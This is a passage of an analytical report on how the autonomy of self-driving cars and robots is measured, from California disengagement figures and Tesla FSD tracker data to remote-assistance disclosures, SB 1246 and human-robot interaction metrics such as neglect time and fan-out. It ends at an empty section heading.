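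Apple's figures are the hardest to explain by engineering alone. It averaged about one mile per disengagement in 2018 and about 118 in 2019, though Claims Journal notes that it tested far fewer miles in the second year. By 2021 the average had fallen to 20 miles, with 662 disengagements in 13,272 miles. Software rarely changes that much in so little time. A change in what Apple counted, or in where and how it tested, would explain these swings more easily, but the averages alone aren't enough to tell which it was.

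Tesla, which has put driver assistance into more private cars than any of these companies, barely appears in the reports. It submitted test figures for 2016, according to WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition on Every Single*. For 2017 and 2018 it reported no autonomous miles on California's roads, saying that it was instead collecting data from customers' cars during ordinary driving. Tesla was missing from the list again in 2021, when customers were already trying out its "Full Self-Driving" software on public streets. The software was a Level 2 system and the reporting rule began at Level 3, so the state's data did not show how often Tesla's customers took over.

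### Roads and safety drivers

Cars on different roads face different difficulties. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2020) reports on an electric vehicle that delivered mail on the campus of the University of California, San Diego. It logged 89.9 kilometres of autonomous driving, and the same safety driver made every intervention. In the summer of 2019 the vehicle averaged 414 metres between interventions. In the fall, when students were moving in and starting classes, it averaged 283 metres.

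The averages imply about 175 interventions in the summer and 61 in the fall, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop of nearly a third. Paz and colleagues attribute it to the extra traffic and pedestrians. They also mention that software releases can affect the results, so the experiment doesn't isolate traffic perfectly, but it does hold the vehicle and the driver fixed, which nobody can do when comparing two companies.

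Two fleets of identical cars could report very different figures depending on where they test. Suppose each car disengages once per 10,000 miles in the city and once per 40,000 on the freeway. A company that does 90% of its testing in the city would report about 10,800 miles per disengagement, while one that does 90% on the freeway would report about 30,800. The second figure is nearly three times the first, which is close to the gap between Waymo and Zoox in 2025.

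Readers can't correct for road type with the California data. Companies had to say whether each disengagement happened on a street, a freeway or some other type of road, but they reported miles only as monthly totals for each car, so the number of miles driven on freeways isn't public. Ward cites a study that found systems less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways. Without the miles for each type of road, that finding can't be a rate per mile, and it doesn't settle which roads are harder.

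Paz and colleagues go further and complain that most of the reports aren't adjusted for distance or time, so nobody can tell whether five disengagements happened in 10 miles or 10,000. This is too harsh about distance, since Hong and colleagues based their analysis on the monthly mileage. Their complaint about time is fairer, because the reports didn't include hours of driving.

Companies also gave their safety drivers different instructions. Templeton wrote in an earlier article for Robohub that drivers are typically told to disengage if they have any doubt, but that what counts as a doubt varies between drivers and between companies.

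### The critics, and what the data can still do

Companies objected to the reports more over time. In 2017 Waymo presented its falling rate as a sign of progress. Waymo (2019) argued for "a wider array of data points beyond disengagements alone", including its driving in other states and its 7 billion miles in simulation. By February 2020 Waymo, Cruise and Aurora were criticising the reports in public, according to thevergetoday. That year Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, called the measure a myth.

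These companies had an interest in the outcome, since they were objecting to what Claims Journal described as the only standardised figures on their technology that the American public could see. They also weren't always consistent. A year after Vogt's criticism, when Cruise had reached 28,520 miles per disengagement and almost caught up with Waymo, it was advertising its rate, according to Crowe. The companies could also have answered part of their own complaint by publishing their data on how many miles they had driven on each type of road.

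Their argument is still sound for comparisons between companies. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), written by people with no product to defend, also calls the reports a poor guide for comparing companies, because companies test on different roads. The DMV says it did not design the reports for that purpose. Differences in roads and counting might account for all of the threefold gap between Zoox and Waymo, but they would have to be enormous to account for the 94-fold gap between Zoox and Nuro.

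Supporters of the reports replied that imperfect data were better than none. Crowe called them the best information available. Comparing one company's figures over several years also seems safer than comparing different companies, because counting rules and driver training probably vary less from year to year within a company than they do between companies.

Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 (103 disengagements in 210,544 miles) to 646 in 2025 (244 in 157,561 miles). At the 2024 rate, it would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025. The 95% interval for 2024 runs from about 1,690 to 2,500 miles, far above the 570 to 735 for 2025. Even if the disengagements had come in clumps of ten, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the drop.

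The reports were good enough to detect a change at Nuro. Consumer Watchdog blames Nuro's technology and calls it unproven. But Nuro was also preparing to launch a robotaxi in San Francisco, on a new vehicle. It may have moved its tests to busier streets, put less mature hardware on the road, or told its drivers to take over sooner. Waymo's disengagements similarly jumped from 21 to 292 in 2021, when it was also introducing a new vehicle, and by 2025 its average had recovered to 19,234 miles per disengagement.

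The full filings could help explain the rise in Nuro's disengagement rate, because they give the car, date and stated cause of each disengagement, and each car's monthly mileage. If the rise came mainly from cars that Nuro added in 2025, the new programme would be the most likely reason. If the rate also rose for cars it was already testing in 2024, a software problem or a change in the drivers' instructions would be more plausible. The fall from 2,044 to 646 miles per disengagement is a good reason to ask Nuro what changed, but it doesn't show that its software got worse.

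## What lies behind miles-per-intervention claims outside the state reports?

Tesla's customers have driven more than 10 billion miles with Full Self-Driving software switched on, according to Particle.news' *Tesla FSD Passes 10 Billion Miles With Consumer Autonomy Still Distant*. That is about a thousand times as far as all the companies testing in California together drove in the last full reporting year. The software was exempt from California's disengagement reports because it is a Level 2 system.

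Tesla does publish a crash rate for these miles. It claims one major crash per 5.3 million miles, against one per 660,000 for typical American driving, though researchers dispute the comparison. The rate measures the driver and the software together, so it could be one per 5.3 million miles even if drivers were preventing a crash every thousand miles.

Only a count of takeovers would show how much the drivers contribute. Tesla evidently keeps one, since it has mentioned miles between disengagements in its monthly reports, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. But as of mid-2025, when version 13.2.9 of the software was current, Tesla had never released the data. Outsiders have therefore made their own counts from owners' logs and road tests.

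### What Tesla owners log

Most public estimates come from the FSD Community Tracker, a website that collects records from volunteers. According to Fortune (2025), owners note problems on the car's built-in screen as they happen, the car stores the entries until it can upload them, and the site recognises its top contributors every week.

On the FSD Community Tracker, a disengagement means the driver had to steer, brake or accelerate because the car was doing something wrong. It is critical if safety was at stake, such as when the driver avoided an accident or stopped the car from running a red light. A disengagement because the car was in the wrong lane or handled a merge badly is non-critical. A light tap on the accelerator to get a hesitant car moving counts as an "intervention", which on this site is more minor than a disengagement. Drivers apply these labels themselves, and two drivers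 could easily disagree about whether late braking was unsafe or just unpleasant.

In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised the tracker's figures as a sign of exponential improvement. Fortune (2025) found the improvement less impressive. On city streets alone, the average was 40 miles per critical intervention, up from 21. On highways, part of the apparent jump came from the baseline, because the average for version 12.5 included drives that used hand-written rules. Tesla replaced those rules with a neural network for highway driving at the end of September 2024, partway through that version's life. Measured only from the switch, highway progress looked much more linear.

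By July 2025, version 13.2.9 averaged about 340 miles per critical disengagement across city and highway driving. Electrek puts the sample for this version at 40,000 miles, which implies about 118 critical disengagements. The 95% interval, calculated as for the California companies, runs from about 280 to 410 miles.

The interval doesn't account for selection effects, which are probably a bigger problem. Volunteers choose whether to take part and where to switch the software on. An owner who knows the car mishandles a certain junction can drive through it by hand, so the tracker never records the failure. Someone competing to contribute the most data may look harder for faults than an ordinary owner. These effects push the average in opposite directions, and outsiders can't measure either without Tesla's data.

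The figures became far more erratic with version 14. Gordon Johnson, an analyst at GLJ Research, noted that the tracker's city average peaked at 4,109 miles per critical disengagement under version 14.1, in October 2025, and fell to 809 after version 14.2. Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* follows the data to May 2026 and describes a twentyfold spike, then a fall apparently almost to the level of version 13, with no recovery under version 14.3. The two accounts don't fully agree, because Johnson's 809 miles is still more than twice the 340 for version 13.2.9, even though the 340 includes easier highway miles.

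The software may have got worse, but a high average depends on very few events. If the sample for version 14.1 was also about 40,000 miles, it contained about ten critical disengagements, and the confidence interval would run from roughly 2,200 to 8,300 miles. Chance alone would be unlikely to explain a drop to 809 miles, but a change in who was driving might. If Tesla released version 14.1 to a few keen owners first and version 14.2 to many more, the average could have fallen without the software getting worse. Comparing the same owners on the same routes under both versions would help separate these explanations.

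### What a road test adds

A testing company can avoid the problem of self-selected volunteers by using its own drivers. AMCI Testing (2024) tested versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving over more than 1,000 miles of city streets, rural two-lane highways, mountain roads and freeways. Its drivers intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. With 75 interventions, the 95% interval is about 11 to 17 miles per intervention.

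AMCI's headline figure of 13 miles covers every intervention its drivers made, while the tracker's later figure of 340 covers only critical ones. The two figures also come from different software and different mixes of roads, so the gap between them can't show how much the software improved or whether the tracker's volunteers were too lenient.

A test of this length is also too short to measure how reliable good software is, since even 1,000 miles without an intervention would be consistent with a true rate of one every 333 miles. The tracker's larger sample is more useful for rare failures, provided its volunteers report them honestly.

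In a later release, *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards*, AMCI Testing asks regulators to define failures and "interventions". It suggests aiming for the 1970s certification standard for automatic aircraft landing, which required fewer than one failure in 150,000 occurrences. Applying this target to cars requires a conversion, because a landing is a whole task and a mile is only part of one. For ten-mile trips, one failure in 150,000 trips would mean one per 1.5 million miles.

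### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, in what it calls a fully autonomous service. The public figures for this service are also about crashes. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or one per 57,000 miles. At the average driver's rate in Tesla's safety reports, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, there would have been three or four over the same distance. At a federal estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles, there would have been fewer than two.

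Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, although a robotaxi company may record small bumps that an ordinary driver would never report. Even a perfect comparison of crashes would not show how often Tesla's staff had to help the cars. If they helped often, the service could be safe and still depend heavily on people.

### How people help a car from a distance

In California's last full reporting year, 4.192 million of the more than 9 million test miles were driverless, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a bill about remote staff. Remote staff help driverless cars from an office, mostly by giving advice.

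In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how their remote assistance works. One published reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), compares Aurora's remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The specialists can tell a truck about an unusual road closure, but they can't steer it.

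In its reply, Motional describes a typical remote session. A car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops and sends the remote centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area. The car's software then checks the surroundings again and proceeds only if the way is clear. If the agent can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

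Waymo's assistants also do simpler jobs, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car clean. They don't watch the cars continuously. The software sends a request, and an available assistant answers, usually within seconds, then returns to the pool. A safety driver can step in when the car makes a mistake that its software doesn't detect, but a Waymo assistant normally gets involved only after the software has detected some uncertainty. A count of requests therefore leaves out cases where the software should have requested help but didn't.

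Tesla allows its staff to do more. According to its reply, they can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination, restart its systems or unlock its doors. As a last resort, they can also drive it remotely, in rare cases where the car is in a bad position and this would be quicker than waiting for someone to arrive. They can take control only at 2 miles per hour or less, and may then drive at up to 10.

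Waymo writes that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A trained employee could prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo had used the tool only in training. Waymo calls this prompting the car, though a passenger might reasonably call it driving. Markey (2026) similarly writes in his letter that the difference between operating a vehicle and giving it specific directives can be hard to discern.

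Someone who approves a plan for a stationary car can cope with a longer delay than someone who is steering a car remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the investigation from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The average one-way delays that companies gave ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds.

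Advice from a remote assistant can still cause a dangerous manoeuvre. All seven companies assured the senator that their systems would ignore unsafe suggestions, but his office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The software was driving throughout.

### How often do the cars ask?

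Markey asked each company for the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's driving plan. Together, the two figures would have been a good measure of realised autonomy. None of the seven companies said how often remote sessions occurred.

Aurora replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility called the numbers confidential and warned that they could be misleading, because companies have no standard way of counting sessions. Nuro cited concerns about security, privacy and proprietary information. Tesla's letter skips this question and ends with a general appeal to trade secrets.

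Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual static obstacles, and that this share fell to about 6% after it improved its software. The drop suggests that Motional's cars got better at driving around obstacles, but the company did not disclose the total number of interactions. The share could also have fallen this far if the number of obstacle sessions had stayed the same while other requests multiplied.

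Waymo gave the most revealing answer. It tracks its cars' requests for help by city and time of day to plan staffing, and it reports that software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile. A car sometimes sends a request when it could confidently proceed anyway, and it resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers. Waymo concludes that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance" of the system. This is hard to reconcile with its use of the falling rate as evidence of better software. Its argument better supports publishing the number of answered requests alongside the raw number.

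Waymo (2026) discloses that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that drive more than four million miles a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, although the Assembly Committee on Transportation notes that it is unclear how many of the vehicles are on the road at once.

These figures set an upper limit on how much help the cars can be getting. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most about 11 seconds per mile over four million miles. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, the assistants could handle no more than about one every three miles, even if they did nothing else. The true rate could be anywhere below that. It could be one answered request every 300 miles, for example, if Waymo kept most of its assistants in reserve for emergencies.

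Markey's letter also cites a 2021 Reuters report in which an anonymous former Waymo remote operator claimed to have disengaged the system about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements to California for all of 2020. Markey calls the discrepancy unexplained. Both numbers could be right if the operator worked with cars outside California, or used "disengage" for remote help that the state's rules did not cover.

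### California's attempt to set a ratio

California State Senator Dave Cortese's Senate Bill 1246 originally required one remote assistant or driver for every three driverless passenger vehicles. The Senate relaxed this to one for every five, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 1246*. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 600 people on duty for its whole fleet of 3,000, instead of 70. The bill covered only California, so the actual requirement would have been smaller.

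Supporters of the bill pointed to the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. A low average rate of requests matters little on such a day, because many cars need help at once. The Service Employees International Union, which sponsored the bill, argued that the existing rules were inadequate for fleets of this size.

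The Assembly Committee on Transportation also cited research on how many vehicles one person can supervise, which human-robot interaction researchers call fan-out. Bogg and Birrell found that supervisors did best with five to seven vehicles and could cope with nine for short periods. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a problem and escalating it. The supervisors in the study were watching the vehicles, whereas Waymo's assistants wait for requests, so the study doesn't establish how many cars those assistants can support, even though its results seem to support a ratio of one person to five vehicles.

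The industry's trade association opposed fixed ratios. It wanted lawmakers to wait for the results of a new requirement that emergency officials be able to reach a company's remote staff within 30 seconds. The bill no longer contained the ratio by 1 July 2026, when the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) analysed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces, requires companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for support, except when a wider telecommunications failure prevents it. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Earlier versions would have applied both conditions to remote assistants too, but the final text does not.

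The bill also lost a provision that could have produced a public intervention count. Under the version the Assembly Committee on Transportation analysed in June, companies would have reported monthly how often someone had to control a vehicle manually, or how often remote staff or technicians took control. The state would have published the totals. The provision clearly covered remote driving, but it was unclear whether advice counted as control. The final law instead requires quarterly data on how quickly technicians reach vehicles and how companies respond to events such as crashes and immobilisations. An earlier bill, from 2024, would have required companies to report every disengagement starting in July 2025, but Newsom vetoed it.

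### One fleet, several rates

Suppose a driverless fleet with no safety drivers covers 10,000 miles and completes 1,000 trips in a week, without any disengagements. The cars send 2,500 requests for remote help, but the software resolves 2,000 of these problems before anyone answers.

Remote staff answer the other 500 requests. They approve the car's plan in 295 cases, advise it to do something else in 200, drive it remotely in four, and send a technician to move it in one.

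| What counts as an event | Events | Miles per event | Events per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement by a safety driver | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Any request for help | 2,500 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Request that a person answers | 500 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Advice that changes the car's plan | 200 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Remote driving | 4 | 2,500 | 0.004 |
| Vehicle moved by a technician | 1 | 10,000 | 0.001 |

The fleet could advertise a week without a disengagement and a critic could say that its cars ask for help every four miles, and both claims would be true. The rate of interventions, in the broad sense, is one per 20 miles. California's new immobilisation reports would probably include the five cases in which someone had to move the car, but not the 200 in which advice changed the car's plan.

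The companies would reply that the remote assistants aren't driving during most of these events. Waymo describes its assistants' role as advice, not control, and Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro also stress that the software performs the driving task throughout. This is a good answer to the suspicion that remote staff secretly steer the cars. It also fits SAE International's levels, which remote advice doesn't affect. A car that stops safely when its assistant doesn't respond does not depend on that assistant to avoid a crash.

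But a passenger also wants to reach the destination, so if a Motional car waits at a blocked pick-up point until someone approves a plan, that person has helped complete the trip, even though the software did all the steering and braking. The 295 approvals are harder to classify because some of the cars would have carried on without an answer and others would have stayed where they were. To tell them apart, a company would have to record what the car did when no one replied in time, or test this in simulation.

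Markey's office goes too far when it treats frequent requests for help as a sign of a safety risk. A car may ask often because its designers set a low threshold for uncertainty, and reducing the number of requests could make it more dangerous. The office has a stronger argument that frequent help undermines claims about autonomy. Companies could address that concern by publishing how many requests people answer per trip and how many of the answers change the car's plan. May Mobility's warning about the lack of a standard would still apply to comparisons between companies, but each company could show whether its own cars were becoming less dependent on help.

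## How does research on human-robot interaction measure autonomy by neglect?

A count of remote sessions gives a ten-second approval and a ten-minute rescue the same weight. Researchers in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together, instead measure how long a person can leave a robot alone and how much of the person's time the robot takes up when it needs help.

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) set out a scheme that later researchers have used and tried to correct. Olsen and Goodrich wanted a robot that lets one person get more done, so they measured autonomy by the attention it saves. They regarded a robot that never needs anyone as a marginal goal.

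### The neglect curve

Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot crossing a field of trees and rocks towards a target. The user gives it a direction and a distance. It drives until it has covered the distance or met an obstacle, then stops and waits. Its effectiveness at any moment is how fast it is approaching the target.

A robot usually moves well just after an instruction. The longer the user ignores it, the more likely it is to have stopped, so its average effectiveness over many runs falls gradually. The neglect curve plots this average against the time since the user last paid attention to the robot. The researcher chooses a threshold, the lowest effectiveness acceptable for the task. Neglect time (NT) is how long the curve takes to fall to this threshold.

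Neglect time depends heavily on the chosen threshold. If a robot's effectiveness falls at a constant rate from 100% to zero over 20 minutes, its neglect time is 10 minutes with a threshold of 50%, but only 4 minutes with a threshold of 80%. Two laboratories could therefore publish different neglect times for the same robot, just as two car companies can report different miles per intervention for the same driving.

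Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. Enlarging the field doesn't change the curve if obstacle density stays the same, but denser obstacles make the curve fall faster. The measure of effectiveness can also be misleading, because a robot speeding into a dead end scores well until it has to back out.

### From neglect time to fan-out

When the user returns to the robot, the spell of attention has a cost, which Olsen and Goodrich call interaction effort (IE). In the simplest case, it is the time the person spends on the robot before leaving it alone again. Three measures follow from IE and NT:

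- Robot attention demand = IE / (IE + NT), the share of the person's time that the robot takes up.
- Free time = 1 − attention demand.
- Fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (IE + NT) / IE, the number of such robots one person can run at once.

A robot with a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction effort of 2 minutes has an attention demand of 2/12, or one sixth, which leaves five sixths of the person's time free. While this robot works alone for 10 minutes, the person can attend to five others for 2 minutes each, so the fan-out is 6.

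Engineers might then double the neglect time to 20 minutes by making the robot more intelligent. Whether this saves attention depends on what happens to the interaction effort:

| NT (minutes) | IE (minutes) | Attention demand | Fan-out | Interventions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 17% | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 2 | 9% | 11 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 4 | 17% | 6 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 23% | 4.3 | 2.3 |

If the interaction effort doubles as well, the person gains nothing. If it triples, the robot needs fewer than half as many interventions as before but takes up nearly 14 minutes of the person's time every hour instead of 10. Someone who counted only interventions would conclude that the robot had become much more autonomous, even though it had become more of a burden.

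Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes instructions in predicate logic, a formal language for stating facts and goals. It might reason through a long task without help, but its user would spend so long writing the instructions that the extra neglect time would be irrelevant. They also note that roboticists may spend far longer reprogramming an "autonomous" robot than it spends working alone.

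Interaction effort also tends to rise with the number of robots. The person has to pick the robot that needs help, work out its situation, plan what it should do and turn the plan into a command, and the first two steps get harder in a larger team. If running several robots raised the interaction effort in the first row from 2 minutes to 3, the fan-out would fall from 6 to 4.3. A fan-out calculated from one person working with one robot is therefore likely to be too high.

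### Measuring neglect time with and without a user

Researchers can measure neglect time without a user. They put the robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it keeps making acceptable progress. The result depends only on the robot, the task and the threshold for acceptable progress.

The other way is to watch someone use the robot and time the interval from each instruction until the robot's performance drops below the threshold or the user gives a new instruction. This is closer to real use, but a user who doesn't trust the robot will step in sooner, which shortens the measured neglect time even though the robot is the same.

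Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first tried the method without users and found that it consistently gave neglect times that were too long. Videotapes of people at work showed that this was partly because users redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, before it got stuck. Users also gave the robot short, easy goals because they didn't trust it to sort out small problems by itself. A third difficulty was that the robot was often moving while the user was still dealing with it, and the researchers had no good measure of this overlap.

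Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), the average time from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. It includes any time when the robot is working under the user's eye. They relate it to neglect time by

AT = *O* × IT + NT

where IT is the interaction time and *O* is the share of it during which the robot is also active. Fan-out is then AT / IT. For a car, *O* is close to 1, since it is nearly always moving while someone steers it, and the formula gives the same answer as the 2003 version. For a factory robot that stands idle while a technician sets it up, *O* is zero and the fan-out is lower by one. With an interaction time of 2 minutes and a neglect time of 10, the two cases give 6 and 5.

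### Racing simulated robots

Interaction time is hard to observe because people spend most of it thinking, so Olsen and Wood tested their equation indirectly. They gave people three kinds of simulated robot with identical controls. The simple robot stopped at any obstacle, the bouncing robot could get around small ones, and the planning robot could find a path past any obstacles within range of its sensors. If the equation is right, dividing activity time by fan-out should give the same interaction effort for all three.

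Participants used robots to search a maze for ten targets. Early volunteers, who received a flat payment, often made little effort, so the researchers turned the trials into races with cash prizes. Each of eight people ran eight races with 18 robots, more than anyone could use. Fan-out was the average number of robots in motion.

| Robot | Obstacles | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
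|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Interaction effort did not differ significantly between the robots in either set of races, as the equation predicts. Thinning out the obstacles raised the planning robot's fan-out from about five to nine, although neither the robot nor its interface had changed.

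The test is weaker than it looks because activity time cancels out of the calculation. Every spell of activity begins with a command, so the average number of moving robots is the number of commands times the average activity time, divided by the length of the race. Dividing activity time by fan-out therefore leaves the average gap between commands. This makes interaction effort the inverse of an intervention rate, with the person's working time as the exposure. The experiment's real finding is that people gave commands at about the same pace whichever robots they had. But the gap between commands equals the effort of an interaction only if the person is busy throughout, which is why the prizes mattered. If a participant's attention wandered, the gaps would lengthen and the interface would appear to require more effort than it did.

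In another set of races, Olsen and Wood halved the display's resolution in each direction, so users had to scroll around the maze. Computed interaction effort rose by between 25% and 46%, and the planning robot's fan-out fell from 5.11 to 3.97. Effort rose most for the simple robot, which doesn't fit the idea that effort depends on the interface alone. The simple robot's fan-out was barely above one, so people were spending nearly all their time entering commands for a single robot and hardly any time planning.

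### Forcing people to look away

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) measured the neglect curve more directly. Forty students who had no experience with the robots guided simulated versions through mazes. When a student finished dealing with a robot, the software made it unavailable for a set time, between 5 and 60 seconds, and gave the student a second robot to guide or two-digit arithmetic to do. The researchers could then see how performance fell during neglect and how quickly it recovered when the student returned. They defined performance as the robot's progress towards the goal divided by the progress it would make at top speed along the best route.

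The students used three kinds of control. In teleoperation, they steered with a joystick while the robot avoided obstacles. In point-to-point control, they told the robot what to do at the next junction, and in scripted control they gave it a series of points to visit. After 30 seconds of neglect in mazes of moderate complexity, scripted robots were still working at about 40% of capacity, while robots under the other two kinds of control had fallen to zero or close to it. A student had to attend to a teleoperated robot almost constantly to keep it at an average of just 30%.

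Scripted control did less well in a real building. Crandall and colleagues ran a wheeled robot through a condemned building with boxes in the way, while eight experienced users played Tetris between interactions. Scripted control still tolerated neglect better, but point-to-point control reached higher performance. The robot often misjudged its own position, so the points users marked on the map didn't always match the right places on the floor. If the researchers had reported only attention demand, scripted control would have looked better in the building as well, and readers would not have seen the loss of performance.

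The researchers also tested whether measurements from one group could predict how well another group would manage a team. They used neglect and interaction times from 13 people to predict how long teams of three robots would take to collect nine goals. Another 24 people then managed such teams, with different mixtures of point-to-point robots and robots that explored and planned routes by themselves. The predicted ranking of the teams was almost correct. But in the most complex mazes, teams made up mostly or entirely of point-to-point robots finished much sooner than predicted. The prediction assumed that every robot had its own separate job, whereas the operators of these teams stationed the robots in different parts of the maze and ignored each one until a goal appeared nearby.

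### Slow robots and waiting robots

Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that anyone can raise a robot's neglect time by slowing it down, since a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. In the 2004 races, one person kept an average of 1.62 bouncing robots moving at the highest speed tested, 15 units, but the same kind of robot had a fan-out of 4.44 at a speed of 3. Judged by fan-out, the slower team appeared almost three times as autonomous, yet it covered little more than half as much ground in the same time (13.3 units against 24.3).

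A slow robot may still be the right choice if its job is to inspect every tree on the way. Slowing down a self-driving car would improve hours per intervention more than miles per intervention, which is one reason to prefer miles when the purpose of the trip is to reach a destination.

Another objection concerns robots that need help while the person is busy or hasn't noticed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

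Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 2, an average wait of 3 minutes halves the fan-out from 6 to 3. In a simulation of one person supervising several military drones, including waiting times lowered the predicted number of drones by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation and not realising that a drone needed them. Even when the automation was so advanced that the operator only handled exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. More autonomy could make operators slower to notice that a drone needs them, because they may get bored when they have little to do.

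Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared both formulas with what people actually managed. Twelve participants used teams of two to eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze in eight minutes. To pick up an object, they had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a video feed. Teams of six collected more than teams of four, but teams of eight did no better than teams of six, and the larger teams left more robots behind in the maze. The researchers concluded that the true fan-out was between four and six. Applying the formulas to their average times gives:

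| Robots in team | Interaction time (s) | Neglect time (s) | Waiting time (s) | Fan-out, original formula | Fan-out with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Including waiting time made the predictions steadier but far too low. The original formula's predictions were also too low for most team sizes, and they nearly doubled from the smallest team to the largest. Crandall and Cummings give 2.45 for the original formula with two robots, but the formula gives 2.2 when applied to their own times.

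Neglect time explains most of that increase. The robots were equally capable in every team, yet their measured neglect time rose from 22 seconds to 52. An operator with only two robots has time to spare and often returns to each one before it has reached its goal, while an operator with eight leaves them until they finish. The two-robot figure therefore reflects how busy the operator was more than how long the robots could have worked alone.

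### What the operator believes

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) split neglect time into how long a robot can manage by itself and how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the less accurate the operator's estimate, the further actual fan-out falls below that limit. Goodrich, who helped devise the original measure, is a co-author.

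If a robot can work alone for 10 minutes and each interaction takes 2 minutes, the original formula gives a potential fan-out of 6. If the operator returns after only 6 minutes, the actual fan-out is about 4. An operator who trusts the robot to work alone for 15 minutes will return to find that it has needed help for the last 5. In either case, the company could improve its results by teaching operators what the robot can do, without changing the robot.

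In their study, Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports that the new model was again more accurate in a different test environment. The conflict with the 2007 results may come from the neglect times that researchers put into the formula. A neglect time that ends whenever an idle operator comes back will make fan-out look too low, while one based on what the robot can do alone will tend to make it look too high. If so, the old formula's problem is less a bias in one direction than an ambiguous definition of neglect time.

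Fan-out can also be too low. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* shows mathematically that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate, once the model includes variation in neglect and interaction times and rules for which robot to help next. One likely reason is that robots don't need help at regular intervals, so an operator with exactly the calculated number would sometimes have nothing to do. This argument takes the neglect times as given, though, and leaves out operators' mistaken beliefs about their robots, which the 2025 model adds.

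Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the usual model ignores false alarms and assumes that operators move from robot to robot in an orderly way. False alarms take up operators' time even though the robots don't need help. Waymo's cars avoid some of this lost time because they resolve most of their own requests before anyone answers.

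*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extends the new model to operators who command robots in groups. One command can then set many robots to work, which allows much larger teams, but the operator sees less of what each robot is doing and has less control over each one. Dividing the number of commands by the number of robots would make each robot look very autonomous, even if the operator was closely directing the group.

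### Six seconds per intervention

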